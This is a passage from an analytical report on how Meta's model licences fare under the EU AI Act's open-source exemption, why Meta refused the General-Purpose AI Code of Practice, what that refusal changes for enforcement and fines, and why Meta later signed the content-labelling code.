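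On the Commission's reading, the user limit alone disqualifies the Llama licences, and the EU restriction independently disqualifies Llama 4's. That reading does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Meta could argue there that Article 53(2) requires only a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and that Llama 3.1's licence allows all four to everyone except a few very large companies. The argument has some merit for Llama 3.1 but very little for Llama 4, because of the EU restriction.

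### The Open Source Initiative's objection

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, applies a stricter test than the Commission does. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objects that the Llama 3 licences discriminate against some users and restrict fields of activity, both of which its definition forbids. It also endorses the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 licence denies users the freedom to use the model for whatever purpose they choose.

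Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, even a sensible safety restriction disqualifies a licence. If Meta removed the user limit and the EU clause but kept a short list of banned dangerous uses, its licence might qualify for the Act's exemption and still fail the Initiative's definition. The Initiative also complains that Meta's newer licences exclude "any persons in the European Union". This overstates the clause, which covers only multimodal models and does not apply to end users.

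Meta has publicly called Llama open source for years, but when asked in its own FAQ whether the models are open source, it replies that they come under a "bespoke commercial license".

One theory is that Meta insists on the term "open source" because of the AI Act. Willison (2025), a software developer, used a language model to find the Act's references to open source for *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source because of the EU AI act*, then checked the relevant recitals. Willison found that the Act describes what an open licence must allow without adopting the Initiative's definition, and thought it credible that the Act partly explained Meta's marketing. In an update, Willison added Steve O'Grady's objection that Meta had misused the term long before the Act. In 2017, for example, Meta had a custom licence for React, its software for building web interfaces.

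O'Grady's example shows that Meta didn't need the Act to start using "open source" loosely, though the Act could still have given it a weak reason to continue. The exemption depends on the licence's terms, so calling Llama open source in a press release would not secure it. The exemption could never have covered Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's most capable open model at the time, because of the model's systemic risk. Since July 2025, it has also been fairly clear from the guidelines that a limit on users disqualifies a licence. Ordinary marketing explains Meta's continued loose use of the term at least as well as the Act does.

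### Meta's newer licences

The two open-weight models Meta released in 2026 have different licences from Llama and from each other. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, as Constantin notes. This standard open-source licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, with no limit on the number of users and no regional exclusions.

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License, with what it calls "limited commercial terms". Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it in their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

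The $20 million limit is narrower than Llama's in that it applies only to hosting, but it will affect many more firms, including medium-sized European cloud companies. It also matches another of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term, a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for a specific use.

Even with a fully open licence, whether a model could qualify for the Act's open-source exemption depends on its training compute. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. For Llama 4, the usual rule of thumb gives a rough estimate based on the number of parameters used at a time and the number of training tokens. According to Meta's model card, both released versions use 17 billion parameters at a time, and Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick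 on about 22 trillion.

| Model | Licence | Training compute (operations) | Likely to be exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 Community License | 3.8 × 10^25 | No: compute and user limit |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Llama 4 Community License | About 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 (estimates) | No: user limit and EU restriction |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Unknown; 10^25 would take about 56 trillion tokens | Probably |
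| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Unknown; 10^25 would take about 40 trillion tokens | No: hosting terms, and perhaps compute |

The estimates for Llama 4 are probably too low. Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a larger, unreleased model, and the Act's recitals count computing used to generate synthetic training data. An estimate for Muse Glimmer could be too low for the same reason, since Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. But at 30 billion parameters, Glimmer would need an unusually large amount of training to reach the threshold.

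Constantin's view that the Act rewards Meta's split between open and closed models therefore fits Muse Glimmer but probably not Muse Spark Open, whose licence would disqualify it regardless of compute.

European developers may care more about whether they can use Muse Spark Open at all, since it is multimodal and Meta barred them from its last multimodal Llama models. In its announcement, Meta mentions no such restriction and lists Nebius, a Dutch company, among the platforms that offer the model. This is weak evidence that Meta has dropped the restriction. Meta has committed up to $27 billion to Nebius, according to Constantin, and a partner of that size could have negotiated its own terms.

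## Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code of Practice. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began two weeks later. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

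Kaplan complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He predicted that this overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and "stunt" European companies that build on them. He did not name any measure he considered excessive.

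He cited a letter from earlier that month in which more than 40 large European companies asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter is weak support for his position because it asked for a two-year delay to the Act and was not mainly about the Code. Mistral signed the Code even though, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, it was among the companies that wanted the delay, which the Commission refused.

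### Kaplan's objections to the drafts

Meta objected to the Code before the text was final. At a company event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, Kaplan called the rules in the draft "frankly, unworkable" and said that Meta would not sign it as it stood (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He also complained that the draft put unnecessary hurdles in the way of Western open-source models (Agence Europe, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). His July statement did not repeat that complaint.

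In *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, Nover noted that Google also criticised the draft that month. Google still signed the final version.

Other critics thought the drafters were asking too little. Fortune (2025) reported in March that some lawmakers who had negotiated the Act considered the third draft so diluted that it conflicted with the law. Major copyright holders said it "sets the bar so low" that it gave them no meaningful help. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the drafters got the balance right, but they show that even people who knew the Act well disagreed about whether the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Meta claimed.

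### Where the Code goes further than the Act

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters help any provider show that it complies with Article 53, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the safety chapter is longer than the other two combined.

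Three of the Code's more demanding parts compare with the Act as follows:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, Article 53(1)(c) | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | No bypassing of paywalls; no crawling of sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers; safeguards against infringing outputs; a contact point for complaints |
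| Testing, Article 55(1)(a) | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Testing by independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Reports "without undue delay" | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Most of the copyright measures list what a sensible policy would include anyway. EU copyright law already restricts the bypassing of technical protections, and its exception for text and data mining covers only works a company can lawfully access. The measure on outputs is more debatable. Article 53 refers to copyright law in general, which could cover a model's outputs, but its only example is respecting opt-outs from training.

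Kaplan's claim that the Code goes beyond the AI Act is strongest on outside evaluation. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the recital that explains it treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The Code requires outside testing unless the provider's model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The drafters could reasonably argue that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods and that a developer checking its own work falls short of them, though the article can be read other ways.

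The Code's incident deadlines reduce legal uncertainty, so a company that wanted certainty should have welcomed them. The AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, whereas the Code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and longer for most other harms.

The Code goes further than the Act's wording in places, though "far beyond" is an exaggeration. Meta could also have signed only part of it, because the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused even the transparency chapter, which is mainly a form for recording information that the Act's annexes already require.

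### What the Code asks of open models

The transparency chapter does not apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption. If Meta had signed it, the chapter would therefore have covered the Llama models, which probably do not qualify, but not Muse Glimmer, which probably does.

The copyright chapter applies to open models because the Act's copyright duty does. However, providers of models under a free and open-source licence need only warn users against infringing uses in the documentation, while other providers must prohibit those uses in their terms. Open-source providers therefore do not have to add a restriction that might make the licence less free. They must still build in proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs.

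The Code's security commitments for models with systemic risk end once the provider publishes the weights. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This partly answers the objection that the Act's security duty makes little sense for open models.

Misuse is the harder problem. Under the safety chapter, a model's safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including by further training, and the provider must take its release strategy into account. No provider can reliably promise that safeguards will hold once the weights are public. A signatory could still release the weights of a model whose capabilities are not dangerous enough for this to matter, but it would struggle to do so and honour the commitment if the model gave real help with cyberattacks.

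This is a more serious argument for Meta than anything in Kaplan's July statement. But it applies to Article 55 as much as to the Code, and it doesn't apply to Muse Wonder, which is a closed model.

### Legal uncertainty and slower AI

Kaplan was right that signing does not settle a company's legal position. The Code's introduction states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Many of its measures also depend on words like "appropriate" and "proportionate", so lawyers could easily disagree about whether a company had met them.

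Not signing creates more uncertainty, however. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act, which is even vaguer than the Code, and must persuade the Commission that its own approach is good enough. But it keeps the freedom to dispute a measure. Meta can argue in court that Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, without having already promised to use them.

The claim that the Code would slow frontier AI is harder to test, because nobody knows what companies would have released without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed and have kept releasing advanced models, which at least rules out the stronger versions of the claim. Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market the day it launched. Its Muse agent, an assistant that carries out tasks for users, first appeared in September (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026) but reached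 the EU only in December 2026 (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). The Code can't have directly caused that delay, because Meta never agreed to follow it.

The transparency chapter should help European companies that build on these models, because it commits signatories to answering their requests for further information, normally within 14 days. A firm in Milan building a medical product on someone else's model, for example, needs that information for its own compliance. The safety chapter could still hurt such firms indirectly if it delayed a model or kept it out of Europe.

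### Who signed, and why

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and offered "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU also warned that companies that did not sign might face more scrutiny, ITPro reported in *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

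OpenAI said it saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and grow in the region, The Decoder reported. Google signed with reservations, warning that parts of the Act and the Code could slow Europe down, depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets. Its complaints overlapped with Kaplan's, but it evidently still thought signing was better than refusing.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter:

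- **American:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- **European and other:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

Meta was not on the list of signatories, and there is no sign that it has joined since. Several signatories, including Mistral, Google, IBM and OpenAI, publish model weights. These companies did not consider any difficulties the Code creates for open models a reason to refuse.

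### What not signing changes

Refusing to sign the Code is not an offence and leaves Meta's legal duties unchanged, but it affects how Meta must show that it complies. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Meta must instead present "alternative adequate means" and argue that they are adequate.

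The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company might do this by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. They also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The AI Office may therefore still judge a company against the Code after it has refused to sign. This makes Kaplan's complaint about overreach stronger than the Code's "voluntary" label suggests.

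Meta also missed a year of lenient treatment. According to the European Commission, until 2 August 2026 the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and offered to work closely with them so that they could release models without delay. This benefit was limited because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before that date. Signatories still have a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. They may also receive smaller fines, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

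The maximum fine is the same for everyone: 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so for a decision taken in 2026 the limit is:

0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion

If the Commission fined Meta in 2027, the limit would be based on Meta's 2026 revenue. First-quarter revenue was $56.31 billion, up 33% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). If revenue grew at that rate all year, it would reach about $267 billion and the limit would rise to about $8 billion. Any fine could be lower than the limit, because the Commission has to keep it proportionate to the breach.

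### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can impose fines and, since 2 August 2026, has also been able to inspect models and restrict access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It normally has five years to impose a fine, but under draft rules of procedure, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

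The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

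Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Not all developers of the most advanced models received them, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some companies. More than 30 companies that had either not published a summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright received copyright questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said a few days later that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

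Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. No public evidence shows whether Meta received a request. It was a less obvious target for the copyright questions because it had already published training summaries for some of its Muse models. It may have been a more likely target for the safety questions, because one of its models had been involved in a hacking incident and a company outside the Code was less likely to have had the close contact that spared others a request. The only companies publicly identified as receiving formal or follow-up questions are OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, which the Commission asked for more details about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

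### What Meta has published instead

Meta has published the training summaries that Article 53 requires for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer. In the Muse Spark and Muse Image summaries, both from July 2026, it answers "No" when asked whether it has signed the Code.

The template then includes a question about what the company does to respect opt-outs from text and data mining. For Muse Spark, Meta replies with a link to a page about its web crawlers, which it says it may update from time to time. In the summary, Meta does disclose that it trained the model on data from Facebook and Instagram and on people's interactions with the AI, and that it used more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, images and video, and audio. For the websites it crawled, it again gives only the link, so a publisher would learn very little about whether Meta had used its articles.

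Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) grade these documents. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary 54% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+), with the lowest marks for its account of synthetic data. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer and several of Anthropic's Claude models receive the same grades. OpenAI's recent models do slightly better on transparency. Pleias, a small French signatory, ranks highest, with an A+ on both measures.

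Signing the Code has therefore not guaranteed a better summary. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. All 13 companies on the list are signatories, and none of the models is Meta's. The list is preliminary and probably incomplete, as it omits Chinese developers that the lab had criticised in August for publishing nothing. Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open are also missing, both from this list and from the lab's list of published summaries.

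Meta has released a safety report on Muse Spark covering chemical, biological and cybersecurity threats. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, early assessments found high chemical and biological risks, and Meta then added several layers of safeguards. The report could form part of Meta's case under Article 55. Outsiders can't judge whether the whole case is adequate, because the technical documentation goes to the AI Office and not to the public. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, but the published part of Bertuzzi's report does not single out Meta.

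### The code Meta did sign

In July 2026, Meta agreed to sign a different voluntary code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code supports Article 50 of the Act, which covers what AI systems produce, not how companies train models. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Meta under Section 1, for companies that provide generative AI systems, but not under Section 2, for organisations that use such systems to produce deepfakes or certain published texts.

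Section 1 requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video, and a watermark for text of more than 200 tokens, according to PPC Land. Signatories must also offer a free tool for detecting their systems' output. As with the code for models, companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. But under this code, according to the European Commission, they may have to satisfy different national authorities, which makes signing more attractive.

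Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that the labelling code fitted work the company had been doing since February 2024. He also warned against "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Meta had made much the same complaint about the code for models, but this time it signed. The labelling code has no requirements on training data or outside evaluation of models, so signing it carried less risk for Meta.
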